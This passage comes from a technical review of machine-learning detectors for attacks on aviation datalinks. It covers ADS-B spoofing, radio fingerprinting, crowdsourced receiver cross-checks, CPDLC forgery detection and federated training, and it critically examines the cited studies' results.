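A delayed message is a genuine message that arrives late. Nothing in the row itself is wrong, so a network that classifies rows one at a time has almost no basis for detecting the delay. The paper reports DeepGBM's recall on this attack as 34% in one place and 50% in another, both of which are poor. The other studies use windows of several messages to provide the missing context. Ahmed et al. acknowledge that their system cannot yet detect attacks in real time and that the dataset limits how well it would perform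 in service.

Newer architectures still depend on synthetic attacks. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Prompt Optimization Framework for ADS-B Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives the track to a large language model. The model repeatedly revises its own instructions, and human experts correct them when a revision fails a check. On 500 OpenSky flights with five injected attack types, including slow drifts in altitude and speed, it detected 98.55% of the anomalies with a false alarm rate of 3.61%. The paper also reports a "recall" of 96.39%, but this is the share of genuine data accepted as normal, and recall in the usual sense is the 98.55%. Another recent paper, *基于GAT-TCN-TransformerADS-B多特征数据检测方法*, represents the relations between the data fields as a graph and reports a mean F1 of 0.941, on average 13% above older networks such as the LSTM.

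Receivers do record false positions broadcast by real aircraft, but these come from attacks on navigation, not on ADS-B. Satellite-navigation spoofing now affects thousands of flights a day, according to Frontier SI PNT Labs' *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation Using ADS-B Data* (2026), a white paper to which the surveillance company Aireon contributed. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) uses such recordings to monitor interference, and notes that independent measurements could further corroborate when each event took place. Once somebody has established which messages were wrong and when, the recordings could become a test set that no researcher designed, for at least one kind of false track.

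The same interference complicates training. A detector that models normal flight has to be trained on recordings of normal flights. Chevrot and colleagues, whose recordings date from late 2020, list this as the first assumption behind their method. Anyone who trains a detector on recent traffic near a region with spoofing must first remove the affected flights, or the detector will learn to treat false positions as normal.

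## Detecting false transmitters from the radio signal

A smooth, consistent forged track can get past a detector that checks only message content. But the forger still has to transmit it, and the radio and its location both leave traces in the signal that don't depend on that content.

### What the signal reveals

A digital receiver samples the incoming wave, often millions of times a second. Each sample is a pair of numbers, I and Q. Together they give the wave's strength, √(I² + Q²), and its phase, tan⁻¹(Q/I), which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle.

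No two transmitters produce exactly the same wave. *Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) models four imperfections that contribute to the differences: mismatch between the in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) circuits, leakage of the carrier wave, a stray tone, and distortion from the amplifier. Together they form a radio fingerprint. Identification means finding which known transmitter sent a signal, and verification means checking that the signal came from the claimed transmitter. Catching a forger requires verification, because the forger's radio is probably not among the known ones.

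Phase is informative because no transmitter hits its assigned frequency exactly. If the received frequency is off by Δf, the phase drifts during the message:

φ(t) = 2πΔf·t + φ₀

where φ₀ is the phase at the start. An error of 5 kHz (an invented figure) turns the phase by 216° over an ADS-B message of 120 microseconds. But Δf also includes the receiver's own error and the Doppler shift from the aircraft's motion. An airliner flying straight at the receiver at 230 m/s adds about 840 Hz, or 36° over the message.

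Received power gives a rough estimate of a transmitter's distance. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) uses it to estimate where a drone's transmitter is, and a Kalman filter flags a mismatch with the position the drone reports. For ADS-B, *Securing ADS-B Communication Systems Against Location Spoofing Attacks* (Salaeva, 2023) divides the map into hexagonal cells and looks for signals whose power, magnitude and phase are abnormal for the cell containing the reported position. An isolation forest reached an average F1 of 93%. Salaeva warns that these properties also depend on the aircraft's hardware, so a genuine aircraft with an unusual transponder (the unit that sends ADS-B) may be mistaken for a false transmitter.

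### A two-stage detector

*Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (Ying, Mazer and colleagues, 2019) presents SODA, a detector for a single ground station. Its first network is meant to detect forgeries sent by a software-defined radio on the ground. It takes the raw signal of one message, 240 pairs of I and Q, and labels the message "malicious" or "non-malicious".

Messages that pass go to a second network, which is meant to detect a real aircraft using another's identity. Radar can't expose this attack because an aircraft really is at the reported position. The network receives only the 240 phase values and predicts which aircraft sent the message. If the prediction differs from the identity in the message, the detector raises an alarm. Ying and colleagues left signal strength out of this network's input because ADS-B encodes its bits as pulses, so the strength would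 reveal the claimed identity.

For the first network, the researchers recorded 18,675 genuine messages outdoors and 45,788 forged ones sent from their own radio, either through a cable or in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs reflections. The network detected 99.34% of the forgeries and wrongly flagged 0.43% of the genuine messages. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, detected 78.37% of the forgeries and wrongly flagged 5.17% of the genuine messages. The second network identified 238 aircraft with 96.66% accuracy.

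If every flagged message raised an alarm, a genuine aircraft would trigger a false alarm from the first network about every two minutes and from the second about every 15 seconds. Combining successive messages would help, but less for aircraft with similar phase patterns. The network attributed 8% of one aircraft's messages to a single other aircraft.

Ying and colleagues also trained the first network on some attacks and tested it on others:

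| Attacks in training | Replayed message content detected | Replayed raw signal detected | Ghost aircraft detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed content only | 99.67% | 11.68% | 96.31% | 0.35% |
| Replayed signal only | 38.57% | 99.07% | 55.21% | 0.40% |
| Ghost aircraft only | 21.80% | 0.30% | 100.00% | 0.03% |
| All three | 99.36% | 98.34% | 100.00% | 0.43% |

The table is evidence that the network did not merely learn to recognise the laboratory chamber, which the recording method could have allowed. A network that had done so would have detected all three attacks after training on any one of them. It may have used a different shortcut. The raw signal contains the message's bits, and the ghost aircraft had invented identities, so a network trained only on ghosts could have learned those identities. That would explain why it missed replays of genuine messages, as the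 third row shows. The 99.34% applies to attacks the network had already seen, all from one radio.

### Using only the preamble

Every ADS-B message starts with the same 8-microsecond preamble, a pattern of four pulses that receivers use to synchronise. A classifier that sees only the preamble can't learn from the message's content. Quek, Hua and Lin (2025), in *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Preamble Classification for Spoofing Detection*, tested such a classifier on 255 live signals from 12 sources, recorded in Singapore over one hour.

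The method reduces each preamble to 12 numbers. Four measure how far each pulse's height departs from a forecast based on the two previous messages. The other eight measure how closely the pulses' four rises and four falls match the average of the last five preambles from the target aircraft. A small neural network uses these numbers to decide whether the signal came from the target. The recommended version had an average precision of 97% and an accuracy of 64%.

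Precision here means the share of *accepted* signals that really came from the target. Together, the two figures imply that about a third of all the test signals were genuine ones that the network rejected. An IDPS built on it would delete much of a real aircraft's track. Quek and colleagues also chose the design by comparing test scores, which tends to overstate the winner's performance. The "false targets" were apparently live signals from other sources rather than staged forgeries, so the experiment tests whether the network can distinguish one transmitter from others, but provides little evidence about whether it can detect a deliberate imitation. Quek and colleagues call for larger datasets and a precision of 99%.

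### When the radio or its surroundings change

*On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (2013) described fingerprinting as very unlikely to work for ADS-B, because existing experiments had used stationary transmitters within 15 metres. Later work on aircraft in flight has partly answered this doubt, but accuracy varies widely. *DeepFIR* (2020) used recordings of 500 aircraft made outside controlled conditions, and its baseline network scored 0.50 and 0.62 on two measures of accuracy. Both scores are far better than guessing among 500 aircraft, but far below the 96.66% that SODA achieved on 238.

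Part of the gap may come from how the tests divide their data. SODA's second network used 1,000 messages per aircraft, roughly eight minutes of transmission, recorded over two consecutive days and then split between training and testing. Many test messages probably came from the same pass over the receiver as the training messages, with similar Doppler shifts and reflections. *OrbID* (2025), which fingerprints Orbcomm satellites, found no decline in performance over about two months, except that recordings from the same day scored much better than all the others. It gives the shared pass as the likely reason.

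Switching a radio off and on can also change its fingerprint. AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, connected transmitters to a receiver by cable, which removes any effect of the surroundings. A neural network told six radios apart almost perfectly while they stayed on. When the researchers switched the radios off and on between training and testing, accuracy fell to about 0.5. In their wireless tests, converting the samples into images before classification raised accuracy from about 0.45 to 0.85. These were laboratory radios, and transponders may be more stable, but aircraft are powered down often enough that the effect should be tested on transponders too.

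In the most thorough test from 2026, *IriSig-Spoof*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues recorded 5.17 million messages from the 66 satellites of the Iridium network over 32 days. A neural network trained on the first week identified the satellites over the remaining 25 days with an average accuracy of 97.75% when the researchers first corrected each signal's strength, frequency and phase, and 90.81% when they did not. It is encouraging that accuracy stayed high over this period, although satellite transmitters presumably stay on and nobody swaps them.

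The same study found that detectors can fail in new locations. Guo and colleagues transmitted forgeries from an office, an atrium and outdoors, and trained detectors on forgeries from one, two or three positions. Detectors trained on one or two were nearly perfect in familiar settings, but in some new ones their ROC AUC fell below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate genuine signals as more suspicious than forged ones. Since the transmitter and receiver were the same throughout, the detectors had evidently learned the effects of obstructions and reflections instead of the characteristics of the radio. SODA's first network could fail in the same way, because it was exposed only to forgeries sent by cable or inside a chamber.

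Training on a third position largely fixed the problem. Training only on genuine signals and rejecting any signal that matched no known satellite also largely fixed it, and kept the AUC near 0.97 everywhere. But when Guo and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of genuine signals, this second method caught only 52% to 59% of the forgeries, which all came from one radio.

Chen and colleagues try to correct for the surroundings directly. Reflections make a signal's strength fluctuate, and the researchers prove that the standard deviation of the strength divided by its mean always falls as the direct path becomes stronger relative to the reflections. Their network uses the fluctuation to rescale the fingerprint before comparing it with stored ones. It outperformed the alternatives in simulated drone links, where the channel follows the assumed model by design.

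A replaced transponder is a harder case, because the radio fingerprint changes while the aircraft's identity stays the same. A genuine aircraft would fail verification until somebody recorded the new unit's fingerprint. Many airliners also carry two transponders and so need two stored fingerprints. *Deep Complex Networks for Protocol-Agnostic Radio Frequency Device Fingerprinting in the Wild* (2019) adds that some ADS-B units have an anonymous mode that sends a random identity, which by design matches no record. *Online Specific Emitter Identification via Collision-Alleviated Signal Hash* (2025) tests a method on aircraft absent from its training data. This could help detect a new radio, but the signal can't show whether an airline or an attacker installed it. That would require a link to maintenance records and a secure way to update the fingerprints.

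Neither SODA nor the preamble study tested a replaced transponder or a second receiver. The receiver matters because its imperfections become part of the fingerprint. *BladeSEI* (2026), a dataset of 12 radar transmitters, contains recordings from several receiver channels and days so that researchers can study the effect of changing either, but its first results use one channel and one session.

### Receivers as witnesses

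Cross-checking between receivers does not require fingerprints. In *Trust the Crowd*, presented at the NDSS security symposium, Jansen, Niu and colleagues (2021) use only the list of receivers that heard each message. They took one day of European traffic from OpenSky's volunteers, with about 133 million messages and 729 receivers, and divided the map into squares of about 10 km.

Three simple checks first test whether the values are possible, whether they change too fast, and whether position agrees with speed and direction. The fourth check turns each message into a row of 729 ones and zeros, with a one for every receiver that reported it. A separate decision-tree model for each square learns which rows are normal for aircraft there. Fixed rules would not work, because a receiver naturally misses between 10% and 75% of messages.

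If a forged signal reaches one receiver but claims a position that others also cover, their failure to report it is evidence of forgery. A single other receiver may have missed the signal because it lost power or is behind a building, but repeated failures by several are hard to explain innocently. Jansen and colleagues therefore require at least three benign receivers, meaning ones that the attacker neither controls nor reaches with the false signal. Three is a practical minimum, and detection improved markedly with 10, 30 or 50. The method also works against an attacker who adds many receivers to the network, because the benign ones still don't report the false aircraft. On the day the researchers studied, three or more receivers covered an area equal to 63% of Europe's surface.

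The pattern also helps to separate two attacks that look alike on a controller's display. In GPS spoofing, a real aircraft broadcasts a wrong position, but the receivers around its true position hear it, so the pattern is normal for the true position rather than the reported one. In ADS-B spoofing, the false messages come from a transmitter somewhere else, and the pattern may not be normal for an aircraft at any position. The third check also helps, because an aircraft's other instruments may contradict the false GPS position.

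Jansen and colleagues tested this with simulated attacks, 30 minutes after each began:

| Actual situation | Judged normal | Judged GPS spoofing | Judged ADS-B spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPS spoofing, 20° off course | 13.9% | 78.5% | 7.6% |
| ADS-B spoofing, several receivers | 4.2% | 10.4% | 85.4% |

Detection is slow when the reported position drifts gradually. With scores averaged over ten minutes, the system detected 96% of GPS attacks that led the reported track 5° off course, after a median of 15 minutes. By then, the reported position of an aircraft flying at 800 km/h would be about 17 km wrong. When the track was led 1° off course, the system detected 76% of attacks within an hour, after a median of 38 minutes.

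The method raised no false alarms on normal flights because Jansen and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the lowest score among their 1,000 normal test tracks. A new normal track would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of scoring lower, which would mean about 30 false alarms a day in airspace with 30,000 daily flights. The simulated ADS-B forgeries also reached receivers picked at random from those covering the area. A real transmitter would tend to reach receivers near each other, a pattern that might look more natural. The method also depends on keeping the receivers' locations secret.

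*Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* found that clock errors in volunteers' receivers can make an aircraft appear to jump. Its filter discarded about 94% of the 54,309 suspicious jumps recorded during an official warning about unreliable GPS near Incheon, South Korea, because the positions still fitted the surrounding track. It then grouped the remaining jumps into events that affected at least two aircraft, and found 250 during the warning and none in the four weeks before. GPS interference tends to affect several aircraft in one area, which gives another way to distinguish it from a single forged track. The aircraft's own quality indicators were little help because they stayed high for more than 99% of the confirmed anomalies.

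None of these methods works over the open sea, where there are no volunteers to run receivers. A fingerprint needs only one receiver, so a satellite could in principle check it, but the satellite studies above used receivers on the ground to pick up signals from satellites.

### Recognising jamming

A receiver that has lost a link can't tell from the loss alone whether the cause is jamming, a fault or distance. *Signal Classification for Safety Critical Aeronautical Communications for Anti-Jamming using Artificial Intelligence* (Asif, Hu and colleagues, 2021) studied a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along its input, as an alternative to traditional methods of recognising a signal's modulation. Modulation is the way a transmitter varies the wave to carry bits. For example, ADS-B shifts the timing of pulses, while VDL Mode 2 changes the phase in steps. If a channel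 reserved for one kind of signal contains another, something is interfering. This check would miss a jammer that used the expected modulation.

Recognising interference doesn't restore the link, so the result has to go to a system that can respond. CORDIS's *Software defined networking architecture augmented with Artificial Intelligence to improve aeronautical communications*, a European Commission project page, lists the study beside work on choosing among several radio links, which could let an aircraft switch when one is jammed. *Artificial intelligence based adaptive interference mitigation for aviation communication systems* (2025) notes that most machine-learning models for classifying interference perform poorly when the radio environment keeps changing, as it does around an aircraft in flight.

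## Detecting forged controller-pilot messages and training across organisations

A receiver can check a position report against the laws of motion and the radio signal that carried it. Clearances are harder to check because they are instructions, which can't be true or false. "Climb to flight level 360" (36,000 feet) makes sense if the controller wants the aircraft at that level, which only the controller knows. A detector for CPDLC, the text link between controllers and pilots, therefore has to rely on indirect signs that someone other than the controller sent the message.

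A CPDLC detector also has much less data to learn from than an ADS-B detector. Jansen and colleagues worked with about 133 million ADS-B messages from a single day, while one of the few published experiments on a learned CPDLC detector had 4,040 genuine messages. Researchers have tried to address the shortage with federated learning, in which several organisations train one detector together without sharing their raw data.

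### What a detector can read in a message

CPDLC messages travel unencrypted over VHF, so a detector with a suitable receiver can read every field. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* describes how pilots compose messages by choosing predefined phrases or typing free text. The predefined phrases have fixed codes, so a program can tell a climb clearance from a frequency change without interpreting ordinary language.

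Messages also refer to one another by number. Suppose a crew asks for a higher level and the aircraft numbers the request 5. The centre's reply has its own number, say 12, and cites 5. The crew's acceptance then cites 12. A detector that follows the whole exchange can flag a message that doesn't fit the sequence.

| Field | What it holds | What could look suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | Sender and recipient, and whether each is an aircraft or a ground station | A clearance from a ground unit that is not in charge of the flight |
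| Message identifier | The message's own number | A number that an unfinished exchange is already using |
| Message reference | The number of the message it answers | An answer to a request that the crew never made |
| Time | When the sender issued it | A clearance that is several minutes old, which may be a replay |
| Message type and content | The kind of instruction, and its level, speed, route or frequency | An instruction to climb to a level below the aircraft |

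Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. Messages arrive late when the channel is busy, for example, and controllers make mistakes.

Ordinary code can check a message's addresses and numbers, because the protocol fixes what they should be, but an attacker who has listened to the exchange can get them right too. The detector therefore also has to judge the content, which takes information from outside the message, such as the aircraft's present level, its flight plan and the traffic around it. For example, a clearance to flight level 360 looks the same in a message log whether that level is free or occupied.

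In *Sliding into the Flight Deck's DMs*, Ziazi, Aleem and colleagues (2026) presented the first software-radio ground station that implements the whole CPDLC protocol. They used it to validate attacks, including fake flight instructions, on real avionics of a certifiable type. They argue that CPDLC has relied mainly on its complexity and obscurity to keep attackers out. A detector that looks for malformed messages would probably find little wrong with forgeries from a complete implementation.

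The detector's location also affects which messages it receives. Smailes, Moser and colleagues (2021), in *You talkin' to me?*, identified an attack that moves an aircraft's datalink to a frequency of the attacker's choice, where the attacker can send commands without alerting the legitimate controller. A detector connected only to the centre's equipment would never receive those commands, while one on the aircraft would receive all of them but have little information about other traffic.

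A monitoring receiver on the ground that picked up such a command could check it against the centre's log of sent messages. If a clearance in the centre's name is missing from the log, it is almost certainly forged. This check needs no machine learning, but the receiver has to be within range and tuned to the right frequency.

For now, it is largely up to crews and controllers to notice strange messages. In February 2025, eight controllers in Malmö took part in the final trial of a cyberattack simulator. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's air traffic research partnership, presents the simulator as a way to make controllers more aware of cyberattacks and better prepared for them. Such training helps with messages that reach the control centre, but not with a forged clearance that only the crew receives.

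### How federated learning works

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning for mobile phones. Text typed on phones can improve a language model, but it is often too private or too bulky to upload.

Training proceeds in rounds. A server sends the current model to the participants, and each one trains it further on its own data. The participants return their updated weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and the server averages them:

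wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₜ₊₁,ₖ

Here wₜ₊₁,ₖ are the weights that participant k returns, nₖ is the number of training examples that participant has, and n is the total for all participants. Suppose an airline with 3,000 messages returns 0.8 for one weight, and another with 1,000 messages returns 0.4. The new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The server does this for every weight and sends out the result, and the next round begins.

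Averaging the participants' networks works because all participants begin each round with the same weights and don't change them very much. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights would usually produce a useless network. McMahan and colleagues tested the method on five model architectures and four datasets. It worked well when participants had different amounts and kinds of data, and it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a standard method that combines results after every training step.

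Because the formula weights participants by their share of the data, a large navigation provider could outweigh a small airline with unusual routes. The shared detector might then flag the small airline's ordinary messages. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of detectors for drones, suggests adapting the shared model to each participant or grouping similar participants. To guard against a participant poisoning the model, it also recommends signing updates and testing each new model on separate reference data before use.

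### Why airlines and navigation providers are interested

An aircraft may communicate with many control centres in one day, and each centre has only its own part of the record. Attacks are rare enough that a single organisation may never have recorded one. Pooling all the data would be the simplest solution, but airlines are unwilling to share some of theirs, and privacy law restricts the use of passenger data.

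The European research project AICHAIN tested whether federated learning could help. It dealt with traffic prediction, not security, but the obstacles to sharing data are similar. In CORDIS's *Cutting costs (and delays) at airports using predictive AI*, project coordinator Javier Busto describes airlines as reluctant to share private data, such as fuel costs and staffing. SWISS, a participating airline, considered its real fuel prices too sensitive to give to the project even under strict non-disclosure agreements.

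Ruiz, Rungger and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving federated machine learning in ATM*, report the results. One task was to predict which route a flight between Switzerland and the London area would take:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose last month's most-flown route | 87.6% |
| Model without the airline's private data | 95.0% |
| Model with the private data, pooled | 95.4% |
| Model with the private data, federated | 95.3% |

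Federated training kept nearly all of the small gain from the private data, as one would expect when it works well, since pooled training has direct access to the same information. Only SWISS supplied data, so the researchers split its flights at random into two synthetic airlines, which are about as similar as two participants can be. Real airlines have different fleets, routes and habits, which makes averaging their models harder.

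The experiments also assumed that every participant was honest. Keeping raw data within each organisation doesn't guarantee privacy, because someone who sees the model updates may be able to infer facts about that data. Ruiz and colleagues regard this as a major issue in a competitive industry, and AICHAIN combined federated learning with other technologies, such as a blockchain for traceability.

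SINAPSE, a European project on aeronautical networks, also adopted a federated design for monitoring network traffic. For drone networks, *Distributed Intrusion Detection in Dynamic Networks of UAVs using Few-Shot Federated Learning* (2025) found only a few studies of this approach. In one, a federated jamming detector reached about 82% accuracy on one dataset and 89.5% on another.

### The Arlanda experiment

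Khan, Gaba and Gurtov applied federated learning to CPDLC in *A Federated Learning Based Security for Controller-Pilot Data Link Communication* (2022). They proposed that Sweden's 11 air traffic service centres each train a detector on their own messages and those of aircraft in their area. The centre at Arlanda, Stockholm's main airport, would average the results and send the shared detector back to the other centres and the aircraft.

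The researchers recorded 4,040 CPDLC messages in three days near Arlanda, using an inexpensive radio receiver, an antenna and a Chromebook. Each message became a row of 26 values. Eleven describe the addresses and header, including the identifier, reference and time. The other 15 describe the content, with three values for each of up to five parts of a message.

The recordings contained no labelled attacks, so the researchers made 4,040 fakes with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns random noise z into a fake message. The discriminator, D, estimates the probability that a message x is genuine. Training looks for

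min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E denotes an average, over genuine messages in one term and over random noise in the other. The discriminator tries to increase the total by giving high probabilities to genuine messages and low ones to fakes, and the generator tries to reduce it by making fakes that the discriminator accepts.

Khan and colleagues then trained a separate network with four hidden layers to tell the genuine messages from the fakes. They trained one version centrally on pooled data and another by federated learning among two simulated aircraft and three simulated centres.

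| | Central | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Training messages | 7,272 | 6,543 |
| Test messages | 808 | 900 |
| Errors in the test | 47 | 2 |
| Test accuracy | 94.18% | 99.77% |
| F1 | 94.04% | 99.81% |

These scores are little guide to how the detectors would perform against attacks. A GAN is trained to produce fakes with the same statistical distribution as the genuine data. If it succeeded completely, no detector could tell the two apart, and every detector would score about 50% on a balanced test. An accuracy of 99.77% therefore mostly measures how far the generator fell short.

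The fakes also differ from what an attacker would send. A forger can take a genuine clearance and change only the flight level, leaving almost every field as a real centre would have filled it. A generated row may combine fields in ways that no working CPDLC equipment would accept. Khan and colleagues compared the averages and spreads of the genuine and generated values, but did not test whether the fakes could be turned back into valid messages.

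Data preparation may have left further clues. Missing values were filled with the average for that field. A message with only one part presumably leaves the 12 values for the other four parts empty, so many genuine rows would contain identical filler numbers. A generator that produced slightly different numbers would be easy to catch. The paper includes no test that would rule this out.

This detector would have trouble judging a clearance even with better fakes. The software assigns a numeric code to each distinct text value in a field, so the codes for clearances to neighbouring flight levels can be unrelated to the difference in altitude, and a clearance absent from the data has no code. The 26 values also omit the aircraft's position, level and flight plan. The network could learn which messages are common near Arlanda, but it lacked the information to judge whether a particular clearance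 was safe.

### Whether federated training improved the detector

Khan and colleagues conclude that federated learning is more accurate than central training. This would be surprising, because the central version had all the data in one place. In AICHAIN, the federated model performed slightly worse than the one trained on pooled data.

The gap between 47 errors and 2 is too large to be chance, but the two versions were evaluated on different test sets. About 52% of the messages in the central test belonged to one class and 48% to the other, compared with roughly 40% and 60% in the federated test. The federated version also used only 7,443 of the original 8,080 messages, leaving 637 unaccounted for. The central network may have needed longer training, since its loss was still about ten times that of the federated version when training ended.

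The paper's explanation is that central training takes more time and computing, and that averaging with limited data sharing makes the federated version reliable. Heavier computing could slow training, but it would not make a system misclassify messages. A fair comparison would use the same test messages and train both versions until they stopped improving. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on CAN Intrusion Detection* (Digregorio, Cainazzo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this with a detector for a car's internal network. It compares federated and central versions of the same algorithm, and measures communication overhead as well as detection. It presents the federated version as feasible rather than better.

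Khan and colleagues also compared each participant's own detector with the one it received after federated training, using 100 test messages per participant:

| Participant | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 1 | 98% | 99% |
| Aircraft 2 | 78% | 99% |
| Centre 1 | 100% | 98% |
| Centre 2 | 91% | 99% |
| Centre 3 | 76% | 99% |

The improvement for Aircraft 2 and Centre 3 is the most believable benefit in the study. Aircraft 2's original detector had put every message in the same class, and Centre 3's had put 97 of 100 in one class. The researchers suggest that Centre 3 had too little training data. A participant with too little data has much to gain from other participants' data, although pooling the data would presumably have helped it too. Centre 1's detector, which had made no mistakes, got slightly worse.

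Some of the printed figures are inconsistent. The four counts for Aircraft 2 before federated training add up to 112 for 100 messages, probably because a 90 should be 78. The counts for Centre 2 add up to 97. The text gives the error rate before federated training as 4.8%, but the accuracies in the table imply 57 errors in 500 messages, or 11.4%. The counts for Centre 3 imply a precision of 75.3% by the usual formula, but the paper prints 11.11%.

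A more important problem is that the paper does not make clear whether "positive" means a genuine message or a fake, so readers cannot tell which errors were false alarms and which were missed fakes. The central detector's false alarm rate could be either 4.4% or 7.1%. The researchers recorded about 1,350 messages a day near Arlanda, so the detector would raise roughly 60 or 95 false alarms a day from one receiver.

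The two sets of results for the federated detector are also hard to reconcile. It made 2 errors in the main test of 900 messages (0.2%), but 6 in the participants' combined 500 (1.2%). The reported drop in detection time at Centre 3, from 0.135 to 0.043 seconds after federated training, is doubtful too, because new weights don't change the amount of calculation in a network of the same size. The difference probably comes from variation in how the computer ran.

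### Whether CPDLC needs federated learning

Khan and colleagues give privacy and reduced communication as reasons not to pool the data. Neither reason is very convincing for CPDLC over VHF. The researchers collected their own dataset by listening to unencrypted messages, which anyone near an airport can do. Their proposed server would also give supervisory bodies access to the dataset, but in federated learning the dataset should never be on the server.

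Sharing weights may even take more communication than sharing the raw data. With the layer sizes in the paper, the detector has about 54,000 weights. Aircraft 1's entire training set was 1,177 messages of 26 values each, or about 31,000 numbers. Sending that data once would take less capacity than a single round of weights, and training takes many rounds. At 4 bytes per weight, one update would occupy an entire VDL Mode 2 channel for about 55 seconds. An airline would have to send updates over some other connection, such as an airport network after landing.

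Federated learning makes more sense where outsiders cannot read the messages. Airlines' own messages on ACARS may be commercially sensitive, and some airlines encrypt them. If LDACS, the planned long-range link, encrypts its traffic, only the organisations at each end of the link will have readable messages to train on. Federated learning can also make sense for CPDLC, because a provider's full logs cover far more than one antenna can receive, and the provider may have legal or commercial reasons not to share them. However, a provider that runs all the centres in a country can pool its own logs without federated learning.

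### A detector for LDACS without LDACS traffic

Data is scarcest for LDACS, which no airline uses yet. In the conference poster *FL-Guard*, Khan, Braeken and colleagues (2022) proposed what they believed was the first federated attack detector for LDACS. They divided 4,000 samples among four simulated aircraft, trained a network with two hidden layers on each, and averaged the networks' weights with the formula above. They used one tenth of the data for testing.

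The poster reports a test accuracy of 87% in its main text and 89% in its abstract and conclusion. The introduction describes 89% as the accuracy "for attack class", so the two figures may measure different things, but the other passages present both as overall accuracy. The difference is only eight of the 400 test messages. The more serious uncertainty is how the errors divide between false alarms and missed attacks, because FL-Guard drops any message it flags, so each false alarm would delete a genuine message.

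The data were ADS-B messages, not LDACS traffic, with fields such as position, speed and transponder code. The normal messages came from aircraft near Arlanda and the attacks came from an ADS-B simulator, so a network could learn to recognise the simulator instead of an attack, as with the dataset of Ahmed et al. The threat model also belongs to ADS-B, because it assumes that an attacker can read and alter plain-text messages. The poster tests no attack that gets past the cryptography of LDACS, such as one with a stolen key.

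It also presents federated learning as a protection against poisoning. Leaving data with their owners makes it harder to corrupt all the data in one place, but it also means that nobody else can check the updates each participant sends to the server against the underlying data.

More recent work on LDACS still concentrates on authentication. *Evaluating Future Air Traffic Management Security* (Spalas, 2026) examines a proposal to identify devices by physical unclonable functions, circuits whose tiny manufacturing differences give each chip its own responses. An attacker can train a machine-learning model to predict these responses and so impersonate the device. The circuits also change as they age, which could lock out genuine equipment. Spalas recommends conventional public-key certificates instead. Researchers cannot properly test a detector for LDACS until they have LDACS traffic.

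### The onboard filter that lacked data

The European project vACCINE aimed to build a product for existing datalinks. The call for proposals, CORDIS's *Machine learning to detect Cyber intrusion and anomalies*, specified an onboard security filter that would detect intrusions in digital messages from the ground accurately enough for cyber protection. The partners planned to train the filter on real datalink messages, follow the applicable certification standards and validate it on a test bed at Thales, the avionics manufacturer.

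The datasets the project team expected did not arrive, and the pandemic added to the delay. According to the project's final report, CORDIS's *AeronautiCal Cyber INtrusion dEtection mechanism*, the team then brought in Linköping University, where Khan, Gaba and Gurtov worked, and obtained data and compared several algorithms. After a lengthy analysis, the team concluded that the available data could not support an industrially feasible filter and dropped the onboard product. The project ended in May 2022 with a security model for ground-to-air communication and a set of lessons.

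The final report says the project showed that machine learning can detect intrusions, but it gives no detection rates. The decision to drop the filter is better evidence of how ready the technology was, because the partners had a strong incentive to deliver one. A high score on generated fakes, such as the 99.77% from Arlanda, was evidently not enough to justify installing a detector in an aircraft.

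The partners proposed starting with a detector on the ground instead. A control centre exchanges messages with many aircraft, so it accumulates data faster than any one of them, and engineers can update its computers without modifying certified avionics. It can also combine messages with radar tracks and flight plans, which would supply the context that the Arlanda detector lacked. However, a ground detector would miss the attack that Smailes and colleagues described, in which forged commands go straight to the aircraft, unless it had receivers monitoring the radio channels. Even those receivers would have gaps in coverage at low altitude and over the sea.

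### Work since 2022

Research on CPDLC in 2025 and 2026 has mostly covered attacks and cryptography, and there seems to be no new learned detector for CPDLC, ACARS or LDACS traffic to compare with the 2022 experiments. New detectors, such as the one by Ngamboé and colleagues, use ADS-B, for which anyone can obtain large numbers of recorded flights.

The closest work using language models deals with voice communication. Pilots repeat a controller's spoken instructions so that the controller can catch misunderstandings. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks these readbacks with a language model. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, includes examples in the model's instructions, and adds a classifier that can recognise kinds of input outside its known categories. With only a few examples, the system reached 91.05% accuracy in that recognition task and corrected 96.63% of the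 anomalous readbacks. It also explains its decisions, which a controller would need in order to act on them.

Checking readbacks is easier than detecting forgeries because the system can compare the controller's instruction with the pilot's version. A crew that receives a forged clearance has no genuine one to compare it with. Forgeries are also harder to detect because the forger chooses the wording, whereas readback errors are accidental. A language model might still be useful for checking CPDLC's free text, which fixed codes do not cover, or for comparing a clearance with the flight plan and recent messages. Those uses would need their own tests, with forged clearances in which only one important field is wrong.

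Researchers could use the test environment that Ziazi and colleagues developed with avionics manufacturers and navigation providers to record forged messages as real equipment receives them. If they also recorded genuine messages sent through the same equipment, a detector could not succeed by recognising the source of the data. The recordings would cover only the attacks that the researchers thought of, and a laboratory cannot reproduce the variety of a busy control centre. Measuring a realistic false positive rate would still require long logs of ordinary traffic from airlines and navigation providers.

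## Monitoring the ground network and acting on an alarm

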